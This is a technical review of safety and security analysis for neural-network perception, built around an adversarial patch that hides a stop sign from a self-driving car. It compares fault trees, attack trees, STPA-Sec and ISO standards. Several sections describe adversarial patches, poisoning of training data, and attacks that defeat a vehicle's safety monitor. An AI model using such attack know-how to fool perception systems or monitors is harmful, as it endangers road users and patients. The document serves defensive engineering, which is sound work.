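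The monitors treat each part as a black box, so they can detect wrong outputs from an intact network, including those caused by an attack. But they search for the smallest explanation, which suits accidental faults better than attacks. For example, a camera, a lidar and a radar might all cover the same stretch of road. If an attacker makes the camera and the lidar report a free road while the radar correctly reports an obstacle, the smallest explanation is a single fault in the radar. A cautious designer would make the car slow down whenever the sensors disagree, whichever one the monitor identifies as faulty, but an attacker could then slow the car by causing disagreements.

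Sensor redundancy supports the claim that an attacker cannot hide an obstacle by deceiving only the camera, provided that another sensor can detect the obstacle and the car acts on that detection. The claim does not cover false obstacles, signs that only a camera can read, or attackers who can deceive both sensors.

Redundancy over time gives even less protection against a patch that stays in view. The frame-width defence is more effective because it draws a new random number for each frame, so one successful injection does not make the next more likely, as long as the attacker cannot read the number. Requiring several detections in a row can support the claim that isolated errors will not trigger braking, but for attacks an engineer also has to show that success in one frame does not raise the chance of success in the next.

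## Hazard analyses that include insufficiencies and attackers

Measured attack rates and certified defences help only with attacks that somebody has listed. Several research groups have therefore extended the methods for listing hazards to include functional insufficiencies, attackers or both. These methods are easier to compare on a single hazard, in which a driverless car does not stop at a junction because a patch hides the stop sign. A conventional FMEA of the camera would have no entry for this, since no part fails. A conventional fault tree might include the event "the network misses the sign", but with a probability measured on ordinary signs.

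### Component fault trees with an attacker

In a component fault tree, each component of the system has its own tree. Ports connect the trees, so a failure leaving one component enters the next. Steiner (2016), in *Integrating Security Concerns into Safety Analysis of Embedded Systems*, adds the attacker as another component.

Safety engineers first build an ordinary fault tree. Security engineers then search it for events that an attacker could cause, especially at sensors and communication links. Steiner gives the example of a laser pointer that blinds a robot's range finder, so the robot ignores a real obstacle or reacts to one that is not there. The engineers check each event against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that includes spoofing, tampering and denial of service. If an attack could cause the event, they add an OR gate and connect it to the attacker component.

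For the patched stop sign, the tree would contain these entries:

- The sign-recognition component has the output "stop sign not reported", with an OR gate below it.
- One input to the gate is "network misses an unaltered sign", which has a probability.
- The other input is "sign altered", which comes from the attacker component.
- Inside the attacker component, an AND gate joins "attacker obtains a working pattern" and "attacker attaches it to the sign".

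Steiner advises against giving the attack events probabilities. Companies publish little about successful attacks, and whether anyone attempts one depends on motive, money and access. The steps of an attack are also not independent, because an attacker who completes one step will usually try the next. Steiner instead rates the likelihood *L* of each attack event as low, medium or high, scored 1 to 3, and combines the scores:

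$$L_{\text{AND}}=\min(L_1,\dots,L_n),\qquad L_{\text{OR}}=\max(L_1,\dots,L_n)$$

If obtaining the pattern is rated medium and attaching it is rated high, the patch attack is rated medium. A cut set with both faults and attacks has a probability for the faults and a separate likelihood for the attacks.

The patch alone forms a cut set that contains only attacks. Steiner recommends adding a countermeasure to such sets, so that the accident also requires a fault. Suppose the car also checks a map, and the map omits one stop sign in 1,000. The car then runs the sign only if the patch works and the map is wrong, so the probability is at most one in 1,000 per sign, however common attackers are. This limit is probably the most useful feature of the method, because the analyst can calculate it without knowing how often people attack. However, it assumes that attackers ignore the map when they choose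 a sign. An attacker could pick a temporary stop sign at roadworks, which may not be on any map.

The likelihood ratings are less reliable. To allow for several attackers at once, Steiner offers another rule for OR gates, where *m* is the number of levels on the scale:

$$L_{\text{OR}}=\left\lceil m\left(1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-\frac{L_i}{m}\Big)\right)\right\rceil$$

With three attacks rated low, the expression inside the outer brackets is 1 − (2/3)³, or 0.70. Multiplying by 3 and rounding up gives 3, so three unlikely attacks together receive the highest rating, while the simpler rule gives them the lowest. An analyst can therefore change the rating from lowest to highest by changing the formula.

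Steiner applied the method to RAVON, a 750 kg off-road robot. It has cameras and laser scanners, but the analysis covered only its emergency-stop circuit, the last protection if the sensors miss an obstacle. Of the tree's 126 minimal cut sets, 21 contained only faults, 15 contained only attacks, and 90 contained both.

The overall result was a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ and a likelihood of "high". Faults alone contribute about 2 × 10⁻⁵ of that probability. The other 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ comes from combinations of one fault and two attacks, calculated as if the attacks were certain to occur. The total leaves out the 15 attack-only sets, which have no assigned probability. It is therefore higher than the failure probability without attackers, but it is not an upper limit on the probability with them.

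### Deficiencies and Bayesian networks

Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* adds deficiencies, rather than an attacker, to component fault trees. A deficiency is a functional insufficiency together with the condition that triggers it. Zeller, of Siemens, presented the method at a 2023 conference of the systems engineering organisation INCOSE. The example was a small rover that brakes automatically, using ultrasonic sensors and a YOLO network that detects pedestrians. The hazards were a collision and an unintended stop.

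The entry for the stop sign would be a deficiency such as "the network misses partly covered signs, and something covers this one", which would apply to snow and leaves as well as patches. Zeller's presentation does not mention attackers, so an analyst would have to think of the patch without help from the method.

Zeller also avoids probabilities, because no method for quantifying deficiencies exists yet. The analysis lists the cut sets and shows where a protection is missing. Zeller adds that it is sometimes better to draw the insufficiency and its trigger as separate events. A patch is a good example, because testers can measure how often the network misses a covered sign, but how often signs are covered depends on the weather for snow and on people for patches.

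Zeller suggests Bayesian networks as a possible way to quantify the analysis. In a Bayesian network, each event has a table with its probability for every combination of its causes. A table can include a 30% probability that a patch makes the camera miss the sign, whereas an ordinary AND or OR gate allows only "always" or "never". A single "patch present" event can also affect two cameras, so the calculation includes the dependence between them.

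An analyst can also calculate backwards from an accident to its cause. In the earlier two-channel example, an attacker was present in one encounter in 10,000 and fooled both channels 30% of the time. After a joint miss, the probability that an attacker was present is therefore 97%, and an accident investigator would have good reason to look for a patch. If attackers are present in only one encounter in a million, the probability falls to 23%. The network handles dependence better than a fault tree, but not if the analyst merely converts the tree without changing its gates, as Dai and Kantarci did. It also still requires an estimate of how often people attack.

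### Attack trees with measured error rates

The top event of an attack tree is the attacker's goal. *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi, 2023) adapts these trees to image recognition, with "stop sign misread" as one of the goals. The tree divides attacks by whether they are physical or digital, how the attacker computes them and how much the attacker knows. Each scenario at the bottom combines methods for computing a pattern with the practical steps for using it. The sticker scenario uses Eykholt and colleagues' method and has two steps, "get model information" and "set the stickers".

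The probability of a scenario is

$$P_{\text{scenario}}=\max_j\,(e_j\,g_j)\times\prod_k q_k$$

where *e*ⱼ is the measured error rate that method *j* causes, *g*ⱼ is a factor for how easy the method is to use, and *q*ₖ is the probability that step *k* succeeds. Further up the tree, Yamaguchi adds the scenarios together, each weighted by how common that type of attack is assumed to be.

Suppose the stickers cause an error in 80% of images. Yamaguchi sets *g* at 0.9 for methods in a widely used software library and 0.7 for other methods, such as this one. If the two steps have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, the scenario has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.001, or 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. Only the 80% would come from an experiment. Yamaguchi chose all the step probabilities from the range 0.01 to 0.1, so the probability of a two-step scenario can vary by a factor of 100 while the measured error rate stays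 the same.

For a network that reads German road signs, the tree had seven scenarios and 68 nodes, and the attack probability was 5.39 × 10⁻⁵. Yamaguchi measured the error rates on 50 images. The attack probability is closest to the chance that one attempted attack succeeds, if the attempt is typical of the assumed mix, and is not a rate per hour or per sign. To use it in a fault tree, an analyst would still need the number of attempts per sign. The road-sign tree also ends with a misread sign, so the analyst would need another calculation to determine whether the car runs the stop line.

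The method is more useful for comparing countermeasures. Yamaguchi tested four on a network that classifies pictures of clothing. Adversarial training raised the attack probability from 1.05 × 10⁻³ to 1.58 × 10⁻³. It stopped most transfer attacks, which are computed on substitute networks, but made the network more vulnerable to one query-based attack. Combining the training with a limit on queries lowered the probability to 1.31 × 10⁻⁵. A designer who tested only transfer attacks would have considered the training a success, so listing the other attack routes helped.

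The calculation probably overstates the benefit of the query limit, which on its own lowered the attack probability by a factor of almost 40. Where the tree includes all three levels of attacker knowledge, Yamaguchi gives 60% of the weight to attackers who use queries, 30% to those who use a substitute network and 10% to those who know the model. When the limit blocks queries, the 60% stays on the blocked route and adds nothing to the attack probability. Real attackers could switch routes, and if they all turned to substitute networks, the contribution of that route would triple.

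### Unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, rather than starting from broken parts (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025, *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*). The analyst draws the system as layers, each of which controls the one below and receives information back from it. An extension, STPA-Sec, also considers people who deliberately interfere with the system.

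For the stop sign, the steps would produce these entries:

1. The loss is an injury in a collision at the junction.
2. The hazard is that the car enters the junction without stopping.
3. The control action is the planner's command to brake for the stop line.
4. The action is unsafe if the planner gives no command although there is a stop sign, or gives it too late.
5. The constraint is that the car must stop at every junction with a stop sign, even if the camera reports none.

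The analyst explains the missing command by tracing the information back to its source. The planner has no record of a sign because the network did not report one, and the network missed the sign because somebody had put a patch on it. Snow, a laser or a manipulated data link could also lead to the missing command.

The constraint doesn't mention cameras or patches, so it also applies to attacks not yet invented. A designer could meet it with a map or with signals from the junction. STPA can also reveal errors that a fault tree based on missed and false objects would omit. In Xie and colleagues' attack on camera drones, an umbrella made a drone fly too close to the person it was following. An analyst who asks when the command "fly forwards" is unsafe would probably answer "when the person is already close", even without knowing about any attack.

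STPA doesn't require or produce probabilities, so an analyst who has listed both the patch and the snow needs another method to decide which deserves more money.

### An automated version for medical devices

In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) present a tool that automates part of the analysis to help analysts apply STPA-Sec to medical devices that use machine learning. These devices need better analysis. Mitra and colleagues read the summaries that manufacturers had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found that, for over 65% of the devices, the manufacturer either described no method of security assessment or used an inadequate one.

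An analyst gives SAMD a diagram of the system, a description of the device, and the known attacks on its type of machine learning. The tool then works in three steps.

1. It searches the device's documents for the technologies it uses, such as Bluetooth or Linux.
2. It looks up each technology in CVE, a public database of known software vulnerabilities, and retrieves up to ten of the most recent records. A language model selects those that an attacker could use to feed false data to the device.
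3. A language model writes an attack scenario for each selected vulnerability, in five stages from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

Hallajiyan and colleagues tried the tool on five FDA-cleared products. One of them, IDx-DR, screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. In one scenario, an attacker gets into the clinic's network and exploits a flaw in an image viewer to change the exposure of the photographs, which causes IDx-DR to grade the disease wrongly. The other four products recommend insulin doses, measure bone density, assess embryos, and measure pulse and breathing from video.

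SAMD identified all 30 technologies named in the documents. It retrieved 165 vulnerabilities and selected 57. The researchers judged 36 of those 57 relevant, a precision of 63.2%. Precision was lower for the insulin product (4 of 9) than for IDx-DR (17 of 22).

To check whether the tool had missed anything, the researchers reviewed a random 22 of the 108 vulnerabilities it had rejected, and none was relevant. This is weak evidence that the tool found every relevant vulnerability. If 12 of the 108 had been relevant, the tool would have found only 36 of 48 relevant vulnerabilities, but a random sample of 22 would still have missed all 12 about 5% of the time. The tool may also miss older vulnerabilities, because it retrieves only recent records.

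Hallajiyan and colleagues also report that 95.3% of the attack scenarios were accurate. Two other language models judged the scenarios, and one counted as accurate only if both models accepted every step. The 95.3% is the average of the scores for the five products. Four products scored 100%, and IDx-DR, which had 17 of the 36 scenarios, scored 76.5%. If each scenario is counted equally, about 32 of 36 were accurate, or 89%.

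All 36 scenarios started from vulnerabilities that the researchers had already confirmed as relevant. Without that check, the tool would have written scenarios for all 57 selected vulnerabilities, and only about 32 scenarios (56%) would have been both relevant and accurate. The language models judged only whether the scenarios were plausible, since nobody carried out the attacks.

The tool is still useful for a first draft. It took about three minutes for IDx-DR, compared with an estimated five and a half hours by hand. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend that a person review the results.

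A version of SAMD for cars would probably list flaws in the camera's software and the car's network, but not the patch on the stop sign. The patch exploits no software flaw that CVE would record, and Yamaguchi points out that no comparable database exists for adversarial examples. An analyst working through the steps of STPA-Sec by hand can still ask why the neural network reported no sign, so the limit is in the tool's search, not in STPA-Sec.

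### Joint safety and security ratings

Carmakers rate hazards and threats with separate methods. In a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), engineers rate how severe a hazard is, how often the driving situation occurs and whether people can still avoid harm. In a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), they rate an attack's impact and feasibility. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the two in one workflow, so that both start from the same description of the system.

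They applied it to the camera-based perception of a highly automated car and considered five weaknesses of neural networks: lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. Under lack of robustness, the HARA lists a crash or missed detection caused by an adversarial input. They put it in C3, the worst class for controllability, because a car at SAE Level 4 or above cannot fall back on a driver. In the TARA, they rated all three threats from lack of robustness as high risk.

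| Threat | Feasibility and reason | Risk | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crafted object in the scene disturbs the sensor data | Medium, because it requires physical access | High | Robust training, detection |
| Manipulated images enter the training data | High, because they are easy to inject | High | Monitoring of the data's integrity |
| A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium, because it requires physical proximity | High | Physical robustness, adversarial training |

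The patched stop sign resembles the sticker on a vehicle, so the same reasoning would give it medium feasibility, high impact because it could cause a crash, and high risk. The matching safety goal in the HARA is to make perception robust against manipulation. This goal is less helpful than the STPA constraint because it states a property the network lacks but doesn't require the car to stop when the network fails.

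Other researchers have rated similar attacks very differently. Kühr and colleagues, who also followed ISO/SAE 21434, rated specific published attacks with printed or placed objects as low or medium risk, mostly because of the knowledge or equipment the attacks required. Pavlitska and colleagues rated general scenarios and considered mainly whether the attacker could get close enough. Under the same standard, an analyst could therefore justify either a low or a high rating for the patched stop sign.

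Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, not on incident data or a panel of experts. The ratings can help a company decide what to investigate first, but they cannot show that a risk is acceptable. They also do not account for how often attacks happen. Cars encounter stop signs every day, but that does not indicate how many signs have patches, and an attack can be feasible without anyone attempting it.

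### Attacks on perception and on the safety monitor

Stochastic models are better suited to risks that change over time. *Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks* (Kosari, Popov and Roy, 2023) models a self-driving car that moves at random between states. The road may be free of hazards, or the car may detect a hazard at once, detect it late, overlook it or react to one that does not exist. Each of these situations can end in an accident or pass without harm.

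The car also has a safety monitor, an independent device that can stop it if the main system fails. The researchers consider five ways in which an attack could make the car less safe:

- Perception overlooks hazards more often.
- Perception overlooks them for longer.
- The monitor fails more often when perception has detected the hazard.
- The monitor fails more often when perception has overlooked the hazard.
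- The monitor fails more often when perception has detected the hazard late.

The patched stop sign belongs to the first of these, which the paper illustrates with adversarial examples. An analyst would raise the probability that the car fails to detect the sign and then calculate how often the monitor still prevents an accident.

A simplified calculation shows why both parts matter. Suppose that without an attack, perception misses 2% of hazards and the monitor fails in 1% of those cases, and that an attack raises either probability to 50%.

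| Target of the attack | Hazards overlooked | Monitor fails | Unprotected hazards per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | 2 |
| Perception | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Monitor | 2% | 50% | 100 |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 2,500 |

Attacking both is 25 times as dangerous as attacking only the monitor. If the monitor relies on the same camera to detect the stop sign, one patch could cause the case in the last row. A monitor with a different source of information would therefore help more than a second check of the same image.

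For the attack part of the model, the analyst must supply a rate of attacks, a probability of success and a time to recovery. The model treats a car as compromised from a successful attack until it recovers. This assumption suits malicious software better than an adversarial patch on a sign, which changes nothing inside the car, works only near the sign and affects every vulnerable car that passes. For a patch, an analyst would need to estimate attacks per junction instead of attacks per car.

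### Whether the methods found anything new

A method that includes attackers should find hazards that a conventional analysis of the same system misses. Steiner reports that the extended trees revealed additional causes of failure in all four example systems: the robot, a cruise control, a farming system and an infusion pump. This is almost guaranteed, because a tree without attacks cannot contain a cut set that includes one. Steiner did not compare the results of the robot and cruise-control trials with a separate conventional analysis, but removing the attack events from the published trees gives a rough comparison.

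For the robot, any one of three attacks could cause the failure: changing the brake settings, manipulating the motor controller's software or bypassing one of the controller's inputs. The tree also lists wrong brake settings, a software fault and a short circuit at the same input as the corresponding accidental causes. A conventional analysis would therefore have identified the same three weak points, though it might have given them a lower priority.

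The trial on a cruise-control system that keeps a safe distance between two cars provides better evidence. The tree has 124 minimal cut sets, 42 of which contain only attacks. Fourteen events can each cause a crash alone, and 12 of them are attacks. These include tampering with five components, such as the speedometer and the control logic, for which the tree lists no accidental faults. Considering attackers therefore revealed weak points that the rest of the tree had left out. However, a more thorough conventional analysis might have found them too, because an ordinary software error in those components could have the same effect.

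SAMD found 36 relevant vulnerabilities, of which 35 dated from 2025 and 14 had no patch yet. Three of the unpatched ones were rated severe or critical in the database. This is useful to a manufacturer, but Hallajiyan and colleagues did not compare SAMD's results with another hazard analysis of the same products. The manufacturer also has to define the losses, hazards and control actions, so the trial could not show whether STPA-Sec reveals new hazards.

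The other trials mainly show that the methods can be applied. Zeller claims only to have demonstrated feasibility with the rover analysis. Yamaguchi built trees for three image classifiers but did not compare them with conventional attack trees. Pavlitska and colleagues demonstrated their workflow with their own ratings.

In a fair test, two equally experienced teams would analyze the same system in the same amount of time, one using a conventional method and the other an extended method. A third team would then attack the system, and the researchers would count how many of the successful attacks each analysis had listed. Without such a comparison, researchers cannot tell whether a result comes from the method or from an analyst who already knew about adversarial patches.

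### Methods borrowed without their context

Khlaaf is sceptical of applying established safety and security methods to AI. She objects to using hardware methods for software, and she also argues that researchers often adopt a single technique without the process it belongs to. An FMEA, for example, covers only individual components and is meant to be part of a wider assessment. Using such a technique alone can give a false sense of safety.

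She also argues that threat modelling is a poor way to discover the harm a system can do, because security analysts try to protect the system from its surroundings, whereas safety analysts try to protect the surroundings from the system. The scores that security analysts give to threats are also subjective. Even the broader methods of system safety are hard to apply to machine learning, because nobody can yet quantify its failures well enough to decide how much risk is tolerable.

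Parts of this criticism apply to the methods above. Yamaguchi's attack tree ends with the network misclassifying the sign and leaves out the harm that follows. The contradictory ratings of printed attacks support Khlaaf's point about subjective scores. Yamaguchi's result of 5.39 × 10⁻⁵ also appears far more precise than the assumptions behind it.

The best reply to Khlaaf is that some of these methods keep the context she asks for. Steiner and Zeller start from a dangerous event, such as a collision, and work back to its causes. Steiner also keeps the likelihood of attacks separate from the probability of faults. Khlaaf accepts that threat modelling can be part of a larger safety assessment, and she considers STPA necessary for analysing complex interactions. A patch on a stop sign requires both security and safety analysis, because the patch affects the car, which then endangers its surroundings.

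This reply justifies using the methods to find causes and choose protections, but it does not answer the objection about tolerable risk. Khlaaf proposes defining the conditions in which the system should work and assessing the risks within them. This helps with snow, since a company can keep its cars off the road in winter. It helps less with a patch, because a car that misses the sign cannot detect that it has left those conditions.

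### The methods compared

| Method | What an analyst can find | What it quantifies | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component fault trees with attacks (Steiner) | Combinations of faults and attacks behind a known hazard | Probabilities for faults, ratings for attacks | Four example systems; no separate conventional analysis of the robot or cruise control |
| Fault and deficiency trees (Zeller) | Combinations of faults and functional insufficiencies | Nothing yet for insufficiencies | One rover; showed feasibility |
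| Fault trees converted to Bayesian networks (Dai and Kantarci) | Causes that affect several parts, if the analyst adds them | Probability of the accident, and of each cause after an accident | One self-driving car model; same result as the fault tree |
| Attack trees for image recognition (Yamaguchi) | Ways to make a network misread an image | Success of an attempted attack, from measured error rates and assumed values | Three image classifiers, 50 test images; compared four countermeasures on one |
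| STPA-Sec with SAMD (Hallajiyan and colleagues) | Attack routes through known software vulnerabilities | No probabilities | Five medical products; 63.2% precision, no comparison with another hazard analysis |
| Joint HARA and TARA (Pavlitska and colleagues) | Hazards and threats from the same weakness | Ratings only | One perception system, rated by the researchers themselves |
| Stochastic model (Kosari and colleagues) | Effects of attacks on perception and the safety monitor | Accident risk for assumed attack rates and success probabilities | A model of one vehicle, used to compare five kinds of vulnerability |

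## Standards and safety cases

Carmakers usually choose an analysis method based on which standard applies. It is unclear which standard applies to an adversarial patch on a stop sign, because the standards divide hazards by cause and a patch fits more than one category. The choice of standard often determines whether any team in the company analyses the patch, and which team does so.

### Three standards for one stop sign

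ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions of a car's electrical and electronic systems. The current second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) and its companion parts, assumes that the intended function is safe and is used to identify deviations from it. In the part on semiconductors, ISO (2018) states that the document does not address nominal performance, which is how well a system works without faults.

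ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers functional insufficiencies. It uses the term "triggering condition" for the circumstance that turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The standard applies to driving automation levels 1 to 5.

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets requirements for managing security risk from attackers throughout the life of a vehicle's electronics, including their components and interfaces. It does not prescribe any particular technology.

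The table applies this division to five reasons why a car might miss a stop sign.

| Cause | Standard |
|---|---|
| The image sensor fails | ISO 26262 |
| Snow covers the sign | ISO 21448, as an effect of the surroundings |
| Someone puts a concert sticker on the sign without thinking of cars | Probably ISO 21448 |
| An attacker puts a computed patch on the sign | Disputed |
| An attacker replaces the camera image over the car's internal network | ISO/SAE 21434 |

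The cases in the third and fourth rows could produce the same camera image and the same accident. They differ only in the intention of the person with the sticker, which the car cannot detect.

### How a patch falls between the standards

An adversarial patch can go unanalysed because the safety and security teams can each reasonably assign it to the other. A safety engineer can argue that the patch is a deliberate attack and therefore belongs to the security team, since ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. A security engineer can reply that the attacker never touches the car, enters no network and changes no software, so the patch exploits a weakness in recognition that the safety team should fix.

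ISO 21448 does not settle the dispute. The standard covers foreseeable misuse by drivers and other road users. One of its examples is a missed stop sign, but there the driver causes the error by using a motorway function in town. Its definition of misuse excludes deliberate alterations of the system and use of the system intended to cause harm. The standard also excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. ISO's *Road vehicles*, a draft of the standard, gives the example of a driver who fools the hands-on-wheel sensor with a substitute hand.

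These exclusions cover people who use or alter the car, not someone who puts a patch on a sign. The remaining exclusion is for cybersecurity threats, a term missing from the standard's list of 34 definitions. The standard's table of causes assigns attacks that exploit vehicle vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, but it assigns the effects of passive infrastructure, which would include road signs, to ISO 21448.

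Radio interference has the same problem. The table refers engineers to ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and several electromagnetic immunity test standards for cases where a nearby transmitter disturbs the camera by accident, but the same disturbance is an attack if someone aims the transmitter at the camera cable.

Some engineers treat adversarial attacks as a safety problem, and others treat them as a security problem as well. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and two colleagues, all at Bosch, a major car supplier, treat a patch on a stop sign as a triggering condition under ISO 21448. They attribute the underlying insufficiency to the network's brittleness, its sensitivity to changes that leave the meaning of a scene intact. The patch triggers this insufficiency, and the car may then fail to stop. Pavlitska and colleagues rated such attacks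 under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 as well as in their safety analysis.

The safety team needs an attack frequency that nobody can estimate well, and the security team may stop at the misread sign without asking what the car does next. A sensible division would have the safety team decide how the car must behave when the camera misses a sign for any reason, and the security team describe what an attacker can do and keep that description current. ISO 26262 already requires companies to maintain communication between functional safety and cybersecurity, which gives the teams a chance to agree on this division, but communication alone does not make either team responsible.

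A planned supplement to ISO/SAE 21434 may add to the difficulty. *Global Platform Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), an account of the draft by the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, describes cybersecurity assurance levels. Engineers would set a level for each security goal based on the attack's impact and its vector, the route by which the attacker reaches the system. They would then use the level to justify the breadth and depth of the development work.

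An adversarial patch on a road sign is hard to classify by attack route. The attacker must touch the sign but can stay away from the car, and one patch affects every vulnerable car that passes. Security ratings commonly treat attacks that need physical contact as less serious than remote ones. If engineers classify the patch as a physical-contact attack, they will probably rate it too low for the number of cars it can affect.

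### Components with no special safety rating

A patch can also drop out of the analysis because of a low safety rating. In a hazard analysis under ISO 26262, the ratings for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C) determine the ASIL. Combinations below ASIL A receive the label QM ("quality management"), which means that the standard adds no special safety requirement beyond ordinary good development practice.

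*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, argues that many engineers wrongly conclude from a QM rating that a component cannot be dangerous. According to the paper, every AI perception component still needs an analysis of its insufficiencies under ISO 21448, whatever its rating under ISO 26262.

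One example is a driver-assistance function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software misclassifies a similar road nearby as a motorway. The car offers the function, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The ISO 26262 analysis rates this S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM, on the grounds that the driver is responsible for activating the function in the right place. ISO 21448 still requires engineers to assess the remaining risk, because injury is possible and the driver cannot always prevent it.

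The logic is sound. A QM rating describes the consequences of a malfunction under assumptions about the driver, and those assumptions may be wrong when the software works as designed but misreads the road. However, Abbaspour and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the risk in their example exceeds the acceptance criterion, so that they can demonstrate the next steps.

The argument also applies to the stop sign, although the paper does not consider attackers. Suppose that running the sign could kill someone (S3) and that a driver can normally still brake (C2). Exposure in ISO 26262 refers to the driving situation, and cars approach stop signs all the time, so E4 is appropriate and the result is ASIL C. An analyst who mistakenly rates how often cars approach a patched stop sign might choose E1, which lowers the result to QM and removes the special requirements.

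Abbaspour and colleagues also show how to turn the analysis into requirements for the AI component, but the numbers in those requirements need checking before anyone copies them. One requirement sets a minimum of 99% correct classifications of whether the car is in its permitted area, and a maximum of one false classification in ten hours. If the software classifies five times a second, as another requirement suggests, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The 99% minimum would then allow 1,800 errors in that time, although the other limit allows only one.

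The robustness requirement covers satellite positioning errors of up to 5 metres, noisy or blurred images, and light to moderate rain or fog. Under another requirement, the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if the software's confidence falls below 0.80. Neither would be enough against an attacker, who can search for a pattern that falls outside the tested disturbances and keeps the confidence high.

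### What the AI standards ask about adversarial inputs

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is the main document on AI in road vehicles. ISO published the first edition in December 2024, although Pavlitska and colleagues date it to 2022. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard requires. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, and developers who follow it build a project-specific argument that those components are safe.

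Not every AI component needs all three documents. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applied only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates a battery's charge, because that system has no complex sensors. The paper therefore offers little guidance for a camera, which also needs ISO 21448.

Robustness is one of the safety properties in ISO/PAS 8800, and Pavlitska and colleagues report that the document recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. These measures can help against attacks. But ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards. If the safety and security teams have each assigned adversarial patches to the other, the AI developers receive no requirement about patches and can follow ISO/PAS 8800 correctly without testing one. The document's table of related publications lists five other documents, but not ISO/SAE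 21434.

ANSI/UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products that Gleirscher and colleagues proposed for their train, addresses adversarial vulnerabilities more directly. It requires a safety case for the whole product. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities as a problem of neural networks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. They cite the 2022 version, while *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, lists a third edition, so a developer should state which edition a safety case follows.

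ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers AI in safety functions in any industry. It gives guidance, so a product cannot formally comply with it. It classifies AI by how the system uses it and by how well existing standards fit the technology. For Class I, an existing standard such as ISO 26262 is sufficient. The report also discusses resilience to adversarial and intentionally malicious inputs, so it is useful as a checklist, but it does not set a maximum success rate for attacks.

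Other documents describe how to measure robustness. The European research project GuardAI collected 886 standards in its *D5.4 Review of EU and international standards* (2026) and selected two for close study, ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2, because they apply directly to the robustness of neural networks. A third part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series is in preparation, and the contents list of ISO's draft includes a clause on measuring adversarial robustness. A standard method would make results from different laboratories easier to compare, but each company would still have to decide which result is good enough.

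| Document | Edition | Subject | What it contributes on a patched sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, December 2018 | Malfunctions | Correct behaviour of the hardware and software around the network |
| ISO 21448 | First, June 2022 | Functional insufficiencies | Behaviour when the camera misses a sign, but cybersecurity threats are excluded |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | First, August 2021 | Cybersecurity of vehicle electronics | A description of the attacker, if the company counts the patch as a vehicle threat |
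| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | Safety of AI components | Robustness requirements, if the hazard analysis asks for them |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | Third | Safety case for autonomous products | An explicit prompt to consider adversarial weaknesses |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | First, 2024 | AI in safety functions generally | Guidance on malicious inputs, no requirements |

The gap may narrow in the coming years. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, and its catalogue has given ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the same status since October 2025. The British standards body BSI lists ISO 26262 and ISO's *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) as under review. Much of the ambiguity would be removed if the new editions included a sentence specifying which process handles deliberate changes to the scene.

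### Cameras in factories and on buildings

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, is clearer about attackers than ISO 21448. Its second edition, from 2010, requires analysts to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions when they identify hazards, and recommends a separate analysis of security threats if such actions are reasonably foreseeable. An engineer working under this standard therefore cannot exclude an adversarial patch from the hazard analysis merely because someone placed it deliberately.

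More specific rules apply to cameras that stop a machine when a person comes too close. The IEC 61496 series covers equipment that detects people without contact, such as light curtains and laser scanners, and Part 4 covers vision-based protective devices. Part 4's technical specifications include one for cameras that watch a known reference pattern and one for stereo cameras. They mainly concern internal faults, the ability to detect a person or body part, and interference such as stray light.

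Some cameras monitor a pattern and detect people when they cover part of it. In principle, a worker could defeat such a camera by holding up a printed copy of the covered part. A flat picture is less likely to fool a stereo camera. Tests with ordinary body shapes and lamps would not show whether either type can be fooled, so the manufacturer has to derive the deception test from the hazard analysis.

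Factories have long dealt with workers who sometimes bypass guards that slow them down. Under ISO 14119, the standard for guard interlocks, designers should reduce both the motive and the opportunity for bypassing them. The same approach would suit cameras, since a machine that stops needlessly gives workers a reason to deceive it. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation goes further and requires control systems to withstand, where the risks call for it, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard.

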